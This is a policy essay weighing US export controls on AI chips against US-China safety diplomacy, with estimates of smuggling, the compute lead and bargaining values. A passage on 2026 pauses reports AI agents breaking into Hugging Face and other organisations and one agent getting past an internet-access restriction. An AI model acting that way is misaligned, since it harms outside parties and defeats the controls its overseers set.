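The best-known Track II meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in October 2023, the same month Biden tightened the chip controls. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first one in England with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

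In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, the group called for international preparations for AI emergencies. It met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the danger of losing control of AI two months before Chinese officials in Geneva treated it as academic. China's official safety framework of September 2024 included some of the same dangers. This shows that the ideas were circulating in China while the chip controls were in force, though it doesn't prove that officials got them from the scientists.

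These meetings aren't a good measure of trust between the two countries. The organisers invited people who were willing to work together, and none of the participants could make commitments for a government. Scientists who stayed away because of the controls wouldn't appear in the record.

Samm Sacks attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which began by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

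This is a single remark relayed by an American, but the mechanism is easy to understand. Someone in Beijing who argues for caution has to answer colleagues who say the Americans won't slow down. The Action Plan gave those colleagues an official American document to quote. However, the participant complained about the plan's rhetoric, not chip controls, and the plan came from an administration in which safety advocates had little influence.

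Rhetoric also made contact with Chinese scientists and officials riskier for Americans. Shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

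By September Bessent was leading the official talks with China, so the rhetoric evidently didn't prevent the people who used it from negotiating, at least not those at the top. A senator or a university scientist has less protection. The attacks on Sanders didn't stop his panel, but a less prominent politician might decide that such an invitation isn't worth the trouble.

### Can chip controls count as safety work?

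Zilan Qian, a writer on AI policy, argued in an essay that Americans shouldn't call export controls "AI safety", because doing so damages work on safety in China and elsewhere. She described AI researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or assumed that the Chinese nationals supported the controls. She quoted a saying, "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their circumstances.

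*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, concedes much of this. It says these researchers reason that everyone should support chip controls, because everyone wants to reduce existential risk and the controls do so by limiting the spread of powerful AI. Their mistake is to forget that somebody has to hold the chips. People can agree that few should control powerful AI and still disagree about who. American researchers often assume it should be their own country and its allies.

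The reply nonetheless defends the controls as safety policy. It compares them to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which can continue while countries cooperate on reactor safety and waste. It also argues that the US government and the research institute RAND can work on controls while groups such as METR and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers. A Chinese researcher who distrusts the government and RAND may still come to trust the groups doing the talking.

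This division of labour makes sense, but it didn't exist in Geneva, where Chhabra had both jobs. It also works only if Chinese researchers see the groups as separate. They have reason to doubt that when American safety organisations share funders, or when an American scientist discusses alignment and chip controls on the same day.

The reply also admits that blocking Chinese companies from developing frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily, because models at the time seemed well below the threshold for danger. That judgement looks weaker since Mythos. The reply suggests stopping all chip sales while giving Chinese companies broad access to computing power over the internet, with some monitoring for dangerous uses. Washington has done the opposite, licensing sales of one second-tier chip and restricting remote access.

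Some people inside AI safety have worried about their colleagues' language too. An AI safety researcher criticised the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, in a letter posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*. The researcher thought that public conversation about the competition sometimes seemed "broken". The letter is not evidence that the newsletter caused anyone to lose a Chinese partner.

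Some evidence suggests that Chinese readers can separate a writer's ideas on safety from his position on chips. The day after Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, an influential WeChat account summarised it earnestly and faithfully. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that the account called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters of the chip controls and his essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

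But officials negotiate treaties, not technology enthusiasts on WeChat, and Chinese state newspapers were hostile when Amodei called in September for a slowdown that left the controls in place. His support for the controls may hurt his standing much more with officials than with readers interested in AI.

Some of the apparent agreement between the countries may also come from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so two people can agree that "AI safety" is important and have different things in mind. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against the growing Western belief that Chinese and Western views have converged, citing as an example a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. If the organisation is right, some talks will disappoint even when the participants trust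 each other, because they agreed less than they thought.

### What did the damage?

The timing of talks with China suggests that chip controls were not the main obstacle, because talks did not go worst when the US was tightening controls or best when it was relaxing them. Biden tightened the controls in October 2023, and Xi agreed to talks a month later. In 2025 Trump scrapped Biden's diffusion rule on chip exports and held no official talks devoted to AI. In November 2026 he tightened the controls again and came home promising joint guardrails.

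This record refutes the claim that the controls made talks impossible, but it doesn't show that the controls did no harm. The presidents met for many reasons besides AI, and what they agreed on AI didn't require either country to give up chips, cancel a model or admit inspectors. China could make promises like these even to a country it distrusted completely.

The controls clearly did some damage in Geneva, where they took up time and gave Chinese officials a reason to doubt American motives. The meeting would probably have disappointed the Americans even without them, because the delegations didn't match and the Chinese side didn't take runaway AI seriously. The controls may have done more harm by discouraging proposals for more ambitious agreements, but that effect is hard to measure.

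Chris McGuire thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the current relationship allows. He told a panel that China is near enough to the US to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. McGuire helped design the chip controls, so he isn't the most neutral judge of whether they damaged relations. But a close competition would make diplomacy harder with or without them.

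The best evidence that rhetoric did damage comes from Washington. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in May 2026 that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance. He explained that they saw a winner-takes-all race that America had to speed up to win. A government that thinks this way won't ask for talks, however willing China is. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University similarly wrote in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026) that Americans increasingly see technological competition with China as a matter of national security instead of innovation.

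The belief Mehta described also proved easy to set aside. Rhetoric probably helped keep the two governments apart in 2025, but within days of his remark Trump agreed to a dialogue, because one product, Mythos, had frightened people who were unmoved by arguments for cooperation.

Safety advocates share responsibility for some of this. People from their network designed the controls, and one of the designers led the delegation to Geneva. Safety writers also helped popularise the idea that the winner takes all, which Mehta blames for the lack of interest in talks. The researchers Qian describes did harm too, by treating an American strategic policy as something any Chinese colleague would support. But advocates didn't write the Action Plan or attack Sanders, and they organised many of the scientific meetings where Chinese and Western researchers agreed on red lines.

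Beijing also bears some responsibility. Researchers at CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, say China has not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which leaves the US to shape much of it. They warn that strategic competition could overshadow the talks unless both governments act more in line with their stated aims.

The incident channel could show whether the controls do more damage once cooperating means giving something up. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent running on American chips that it obtained illegally or rented abroad without permission. To give Washington a warning detailed enough to be useful, Beijing might have to reveal where the agent was running, which would help the US close the gap in its controls. Chinese officials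 would then have a good reason to keep quiet, even if they took the danger seriously.

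## Did export controls buy time?

Defenders of the hawkish turn say that chip controls bought time to make AI safe. But the controls can't have done much to delay dangerous AI, because American companies are ahead and the rules don't limit how many chips they can buy. The controls may even have helped those companies, since chips that can't go to China can be sold elsewhere. The controls could hold China back and so keep American companies ahead for longer, but this gives more time for safety only if those companies slow down and use their lead for it.

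### How do the controls work?

The rules of October 2022 covered much more than finished chips. poppinfresh's *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four choke points that Gregory Allen had identified:

1. Chips above a performance threshold, which companies may no longer sell to China.
2. The software that engineers use to design such chips.
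3. The machines that factories use to make them, which Americans may not repair or maintain in China either.
4. The components China would need to build machines of its own.

Each rule blocks a way around the previous one. The US had already banned sales of these chips to China's military, but it couldn't reliably tell military buyers from civilian ones, so it stopped sales to both.

The export controls score each chip by multiplying the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia kept the processing power of its H100, slowed the connection, and sold the result to China as the H800. In October 2023 the US dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance per square millimetre of chip,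 which made the H800 illegal to sell to China. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, stayed under the new limits because it was much weaker at training models, though it was good at running finished ones.

Export controls on chipmaking machines take longer to work than controls on chips, but are harder to get round. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the best process that China's SMIC has in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, SMIC will probably stay about that far behind until 2030. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and Epoch AI considers this shortage the main limit on Huawei's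 production in 2026.

Chinese companies have got round the controls by stockpiling chips before a ban, by smuggling them and by renting them abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

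Some buyers make little effort to hide their purchases. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found in public Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. Most of these institutions had ties to the state and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are too few to matter militarily.

Chinese customers could legally rent US computing power through the cloud until the US restricted it in November 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the rules set no limit on how much they could rent, and that cloud companies don't publish how much they sold. Any estimate of Chinese computing power that counts only chips inside China is therefore too low by an unknown amount.

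### Amodei's defence of the controls

The controls seemed to have failed in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The Chinese company had come close to the best American models and reported spending only about $6 million to train R1's base model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that this was roughly what anyone should have expected.

His argument starts from an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality drops about fourfold every year. DeepSeek's model was also somewhat weaker than its American counterparts, which he counted as another factor of two. A model that cost about an eighth as much to train as the American ones of a year earlier would therefore be on trend. He said Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the figure was $48 million, an eighth would be $6 million.

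Training a single model is also a small part of what a company spends. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. Some were probably H800s shipped before the 2023 ban, and some were H20s, which were still legal. Any H100s must have been smuggled. Amodei took this mixture as evidence that the controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s.

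He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and the US would have such systems, and China might pull ahead militarily because it could direct more talent and money to its armed forces. If it couldn't, only the US and its allies would have them. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but not a hundred billion, and that even a million chips might be physically hard to smuggle.

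The later smuggling estimates are a problem for his argument. He wrote that nobody had designed the controls to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, but Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000, more than ten times that, and its upper estimate is above a million. If 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But these are spread across many companies, and the state has not pooled them. The controls have done better at keeping any one developer from assembling a giant cluster than at keeping chips out of the country.

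In his essay, Amodei hopes that a temporary lead could become a durable one. That hope is about getting further ahead, and he says nothing about using the lead to make AI safe. People in AI safety who support the controls because they buy time therefore need a further argument.

### Can the US afford safety rules?

In his 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated that the US had ten times as much computing power as China, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years. To estimate the cost of safety rules, he looked at two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, which had budgets of about $5 million and $15million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work, about 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion or more he guessed it would cost to train OpenAI's next big model. People at AI companies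 told him the true cost was nearer 1 per cent, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay, and he added another 1 per cent for rules that might follow.

A 2 per cent cost would cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage gives the US a lead of one to two years, that cut would shorten the lead by three to six days.

Alexander compared this with the possible effect of chip sales. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that the US would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. The ratio would fall to 10 with smuggling at its usual rate, and to about 2 with large legal sales of advanced chips. Alexander argued that people who oppose safety rules because they fear China, but support chip sales, are worrying about the wrong thing.

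The calculation works for the laws he discussed, which mostly require companies to publish their safety policies and test their models. It works less well for mandatory delays, since a month-long review could use up more of the lead than the few days he allows. It doesn't cover a three-month pause, which would use up at least 15 times as much of the lead as the rules in his example, so anyone who wants a pause that long needs to consider how long the lead is.

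### How far behind is China?

Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. That average is shorter than the one to two years Alexander inferred from computing power. Chinese developers also learn from American releases, so an advantage in chips may not lead to an equal advantage in models.

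In a second comparison, covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. Chinese companies made the leading open models, but this isn't quite a comparison of China with America. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless test scores clearly showed it was worse. The gap grows to six months if the open model must score higher.

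Even six months may be too low an estimate, because developers of open models may tune them to well-known public tests, and American companies sometimes keep their best models private. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The longer gap came from simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model must carry out a long sequence of steps by itself. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also couldn't say whether open models would match the large jump Anthropic's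 Mythos made in April. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

At the other extreme, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index for the claim that the gap "has effectively closed". Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. As with Abiri's figures, a small gap in scores can still mean a gap of months.

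The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI chips since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. That is about 7 to 1, compared with Alexander's 10 to 1 and 80,000 Hours' estimate of 16 to 1. The estimates differ partly because smuggled chips and chips rented abroad are hard to count.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

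### How big would the gap have been without controls?

None of these measurements shows how much time the controls bought, because nobody can observe how large the gap would be if China had been free to buy chips. The controls could account for six months of a seven-month gap, or for none of it.

Critics and defenders of the controls can both misread the record, because it doesn't show how China would have done without them. In October 2022 aogara, commenting on poppinfresh's post, expected the controls to set Chinese AI back by a few years. China has stayed within months of the US, but aogara may still have been right, because an unrestricted China might have overtaken America. America might also have been ahead without the controls, so its lead doesn't show that they worked.

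A rough estimate is possible if computing power determines the lead. Suppose a tenfold advantage in computing is worth *T* months. An advantage of *R* times is then worth

lead = *T* × log₁₀ *R*.

The table applies this to the three projections in Alexander's essay, as if each ratio had lasted long enough to become the overall balance between the countries. The first two columns of results use his range for *T*. The last column assumes a tenfold advantage produces only the seven-month gap that Epoch AI observed.

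| American advantage in computing | *T* = 12 months | *T* = 24 months | *T* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 times (controls, no smuggling) | 18 months | 36 months | 10 months |
| 10 times (controls with smuggling) | 12 months | 24 months | 7 months |
| 2 times (large legal sales) | 4 months | 7 months | 2 months |

On these assumptions, leaky controls gain between 5 and 17 months compared with large legal sales. Stopping the smuggling would add another 3 to 12 months. The lower figures are more plausible because they fit the gap that Epoch AI measured.

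Even those estimates may be too high. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so Chinese companies might not have bought all the chips the controls denied them. The time it takes to copy also limits how quickly a company can catch up by copying. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months, and twice as many chips might not have sped that up much.

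There are still reasons to think the controls mattered. In *Two Loops* (2026), the US-China commission (USCC), which once called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, credits America's narrow lead partly to its advantage in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. If buying those chips would help China that much, being unable to buy them must hold it back somewhat.

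### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Chinese AI developers have said that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations of catching up. These complaints are better evidence than a think tank's forecast, because a company has little to gain by telling investors and customers that it can't get what it needs.

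Critics reply that the controls gave China a reason to build a chip industry that will make the controls useless. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines the best example so far. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Only about 3 per cent of the model is active at a time, so training takes much less computation than a model of that size would normally need. Meituan also designed the model and the cluster to make up for weak chips with little memory. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible, though nobody outside the company can check it. LongCat performs well below the best models.

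The same analysis shows how much the controls still hinder China. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would take about 49 days to complete the main training run for a model like Kimi K3, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in about five. Developers also need chips for months of experiments before the final run, and DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develops Kimi, still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training. Cunningham concludes that the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they build models more than whether they can.

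Huawei depended on foreign suppliers for longer than it appeared to. In 2022 the cryptographer Wei Dai, commenting on poppinfresh's post, pointed out that the Huawei chips behind an early Chinese language model came from TSMC, which would no longer be allowed to make them. But according to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip still found TSMC processors and South Korean memory. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled both. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

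Chinese factories will then have to supply far more of the parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Nvidia's chips are so much more powerful that Huawei's would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power in total. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, that figure could be around 1 per cent in 2028. China is expanding its memory production quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving quickly too.

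Alexander doubts that the controls changed China's plans much. China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, and he thinks that without the controls it would have used American chips while developing its own. He points out that people who say scarcity only makes Chinese engineers more inventive should, for the same reason, want very strict safety rules for American companies, but they never do.

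The controls probably pushed China to spend more on chips, and its chips are improving. But if Epoch AI is right, Chinese chips won't make up for the loss of Nvidia's before 2030. So whether the controls bought useful time depends on when dangerous AI arrives. A stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s is a minor drawback for someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, but for someone who expects it in 2045, the controls may have used up a temporary advantage too early.

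### What was the time used for?

Suppose American companies are six months ahead of China. A laboratory is willing to slow down for safety, but refuses to let its lead fall below three months. It then has only three months for safety work:

time for safety = lead − margin.

A laboratory that wants to stay three months ahead has one month for safety if its lead is four months, the bottom of AISI's range, and none if its lead is three. Halving a six-month lead would therefore remove all the time for safety, which is a good reason for a cautious person to care about a few months. But the margin the laboratory chooses to keep matters just as much. A laboratory that believes the winner takes everything may want to keep all six months, which would also leave no time for safety.

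The laboratory can also use those three months only once. If Chinese companies progressed nine-tenths as fast as American ones, the American lead would grow by about 1.2 months a year, so it would take two and a half years to regain the time lost to a three-month pause.

An American AI company's closest competitor is usually another American company. On Epoch AI's index in May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157 and Anthropic's 156, while the best open Chinese model scored 152. If OpenAI had stopped development for three months, it would have fallen behind Google long before China caught up, and chip controls do not protect OpenAI from Google. The controls give American companies as a group more time, but no company can safely use that time to pause unless the others pause too.

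Anthropic changed its rules to account for competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it means to have in place as its models become more capable. Anthropic promised in earlier versions to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

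The controls had been in force for more than three years by the time of the new policy, yet the company whose chief executive argued hardest for them still didn't feel far enough ahead to promise a pause. A defender of the controls can cite the policy as proof that a company needs a lead before it can be cautious. But on any ordinary reading, the company's competitors include American ones, and tighter controls on China wouldn't put it further ahead of those.

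Companies did pause some training later in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got past a restriction on internet access, OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

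These pauses probably reduced America's lead only slightly. Two weeks is about 7 per cent of a seven-month lead, and OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released a new model. America can keep its lead when one company stops, as long as another keeps advancing. The September pause and the shelved model could set OpenAI back more, but Epoch AI's figures end in May and AISI's came out in July, too early to measure the effect.

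In addition, the companies paused because their safeguards had already failed, and they used the time to repair them, whereas defenders had in mind a planned slowdown. The companies would have had good reason to stop and make repairs even if China had been level with them, since a company whose agents attack outsiders faces lawsuits and anger from senators.

Critics conclude that companies use a lead to build more capable models. Amodei's own essay helps explain why. He writes that when training becomes cheaper, companies put all the savings into training smarter models, because more intelligent systems are so valuable. A company that gains three months on its rivals has the same reason to use that time to get further ahead.

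Defenders can answer that critics expect companies to use their lead too soon, since Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to stop only once AI begins to improve itself. On this view, a company that paused for six months in 2024 would have learned about models that were obsolete two years later, and would have had no lead left for the dangerous period. But nothing obliges a company to pause when that period comes, and commercial pressure will probably be greater by then.

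A lead can also be useful without a pause. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders of computer systems, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model without safeguards. Mythos appeared in April 2026, so on AISI's figures defenders could expect four to seven months before an open model matched it. If chip controls lengthened that period by even a month or two, they gave banks and hospitals more time to repair their systems. This is the clearest case in which people have used the time for safety, though it doesn't help with a superintelligence that nobody can control.

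## Can export controls be traded for an agreement with China?

Export controls could also make AI safer even if American companies don't slow down. The US could use the controls as leverage, offering to lift some if China accepted limits on dangerous AI or threatening to keep them if it refused. If this works, the harm the controls do to Chinese companies is useful because it gives Beijing a reason to bargain.

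The controls might also make an agreement easier to check, because the fewer chips China has, the fewer there are to track. Training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, usually in one place, and that is hard to hide. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run with chips in different places has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of leading models. A developer using ordinary phones and computers would have to link 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. Inspectors who can find the AI chips can therefore find most of the training that matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China, relies on tracking chips for this reason.

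These two arguments conflict, because leverage is useful only if the US is willing to sell chips, and every sale gives inspectors more to watch. The controls have also created a large stock of smuggled chips that nobody can count. China would have to admit to having these chips before anyone could inspect them, whereas Nvidia at least knows who bought the legal ones. The US could sell chips only to data centres that let inspectors in, but China would presumably give up less for chips on those terms.

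### Who has proposed a trade?

Sam Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), described a "strategy of leverage" that uses American AI exports to extract concessions. He said its supporters included promoters of international AI safety standards and foreign policy specialists who wanted influence over undecided countries.

Peter Wildeford, who works on export control policy, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that China will agree to a joint pause only if the alternative is "a race they're losing". He was replying to alesziegler, who had defended Trump's decision to sell better chips to China. If the US gave China equal computing power first, he argued, China would be in a great position to race and would have no reason to stop. He thinks a country should give up its weapons as part of a treaty, not beforehand. But he didn't say which controls the US should lift or what limits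 it should ask for in return.

Other proposals from people in AI safety also seek a deal without offering to lift the export controls. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage and Werner urged Trump to make an "AI deal" with China, which the two countries would probably verify by tracking computing power. They think the controls have slowed China but will only delay its development of very powerful AI. Yet to get a deal, they would reassure China's leaders that the US won't use AI to undermine their rule, and they don't suggest lifting the controls in exchange.

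The US would lose more under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for the US and China to regulate advanced AI together. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic review in Planned Obsolescence, concedes that the US would give up a "huge chunk" of its lead and that its advantage in computing power would probably shrink too. These losses would be a side effect of regulating both countries, so the plan isn't quite an offer of chips in exchange for limits on AI.

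The closest thing to a concrete offer comes from outside AI safety. Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023. During an eight-day trip to China to promote a book in 2026, he was surprised that people brought up AI safety unprompted. That May, he told The Wire China that the US should consider removing or loosening the controls as a "sweetener" for an agreement. Under the agreement, both governments would review models before release, much as they do medicines, and would stop companies from publishing powerful models for anyone to download. He would keep the controls in place until China agreed.

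Mallaby doesn't claim to know that China would accept. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told him that nuclear treaties were a poor guide for AI, because a reactor looks different from a bomb, while the same AI can have harmless and harmful uses.

He thinks the US can trade the controls away because they only slow China "a bit". But if so, China would also gain little from the chips and has little reason to make a large concession for them. A trade works best when China wants what the US offers more than the US fears China having it. Chips for running finished models may qualify, because China wants AI in its factories and hospitals, and that use threatens the US less than training stronger models does.

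Chris McGuire, who helped write the controls, wants the US to tighten them before it seeks an agreement. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* considers three ways to make Beijing bargain seriously. The US could loosen the controls and trust China, wait for a frightening accident, or apply "maximum pressure". McGuire prefers pressure, which he thinks could widen the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to negotiate, and would keep its promises because the US could use its better models to catch cheating. He wants to keep export controls out of the talks, and would have the US eventually offer China modest limits on American AI rather than chips.

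### When would both governments accept?

A trade of chips for limits must leave both governments better off:

- Relief from the controls must be worth more to China than the limits cost it.
- The limits must be worth more to the US than the relief costs it.

Suppose, for illustration, that China values relief from export controls at 10 today and values avoiding the agreement's limits at 6. Suppose also that relief loses 30 per cent of its value each year as Chinese factories learn to make better chips. Relief would be worth 7 after one year, so China would still accept the deal, but only 4.9 after two years, so it would refuse. China would stop accepting after about 17 months.

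That assumes China is certain the relief will last. If it thinks the US may change its mind, it must multiply the value of the relief by the chance that the US will keep its word. Even today, China would accept only if it put that chance above 60 per cent, because 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The US has a similar problem, since China might take the chips and ignore the limits. Suppose the limits would benefit the US by 8 if China obeyed them, and relief from the export controls would harm the US by 7 today. That harm also shrinks by 30 per cent a year, because American chips matter less once China can make its own.

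| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of relief to China | 10 | 7 | 4.9 |
| How sure China must be that relief will last | 60% | 86% | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Cost of relief to the US | 7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| How sure the US must be that China will comply | 88% | 61% | 43% |

Over time, the US becomes more willing to ease export controls in exchange for an agreement, while China becomes less interested in the offer. A cautious American government may wait until it seems to have little to lose by easing the controls, and then find that China no longer wants them eased.

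The 60 per cent is high partly because the example assumes that if the US withdraws the relief, China gains nothing from it and still suffers the full loss from its limits. China could instead respond by abandoning the limits, and if it lost only 3 before doing so, it would need to be 43 per cent sure. A deal that either side can leave quickly therefore needs less trust, but it also gives less protection against dangerous AI.

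McGuire would disagree that relief from the controls loses value. He argues that the shortage of chips will hurt China more each year, because the computing power needed for a leading model is growing exponentially and China will produce only about 2 per cent as much computing power as American firms in 2026. Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei support him for the next few years. China's own factories could reverse the trend in the longer run. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, reports that sceptics of the controls expect this if major advances in AI take ten years or more.

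If McGuire is right and the value of relief rises by 30 per cent a year, it will be worth 13 to China after one year. China would then need to be only 46 per cent sure that the relief would last. But if the US's loss from granting relief rose at the same rate, it would reach 9.1, which is more than the limits are worth to the US. The US would then have more leverage but less reason to make the deal. alesziegler makes this point without numbers, arguing that the better the controls work, the larger the lead Americans would have to give up for an equal deal.

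The value of the limits depends on how close superintelligence is. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued in February that AI progress had levelled off and that strict controls needlessly shut American suppliers out of a huge market. Anthropic released Mythos two months later, which undercut the claim about progress. But even if the claim had been right, it wouldn't have made a safety deal more likely. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away has little objection to selling chips, but also little reason to ask for limits in return.

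### What did the US get for its chips?

The Trump administration traded away some of the controls. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, then reversed the decision in July. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the administration presented the reversal as a bargaining chip with China, but it was also an implicit admission that Chinese pressure worked, including over licences for critical raw materials. In August Trump granted Nvidia a licence to export the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, Transformer reported.

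On 8 December Trump announced a similar arrangement for the H200, this time for 25 per cent. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank. A speaker at CFR's *Media Briefing* said the chip was nine times above the export-control threshold, and that officials now saw such sales more as commercial transactions than as national security matters. The administration approved limited H200 exports in January 2026, but Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* notes that by May it hadn't agreed to loosen controls on newer designs such as the B30A.

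So the US government received a share of an American company's sales. The decisions may also have calmed the trade dispute somewhat, but reports of them mention no Chinese promise about AI safety. The two governments did not agree to hold a dialogue on AI until May 2026, after Mythos had alarmed them both. By then the US had allowed China to buy H200s in return for the share of sales.

The H20 might have been a good chip to trade for a modest safety agreement, because it was of limited use for training and China badly needed it. Transformer reported that Chinese cloud companies expected the H20 ban to delay DeepSeek's next model. But the Chinese military was also trying to get the chip, so selling it would have carried some risk whatever China promised in return.

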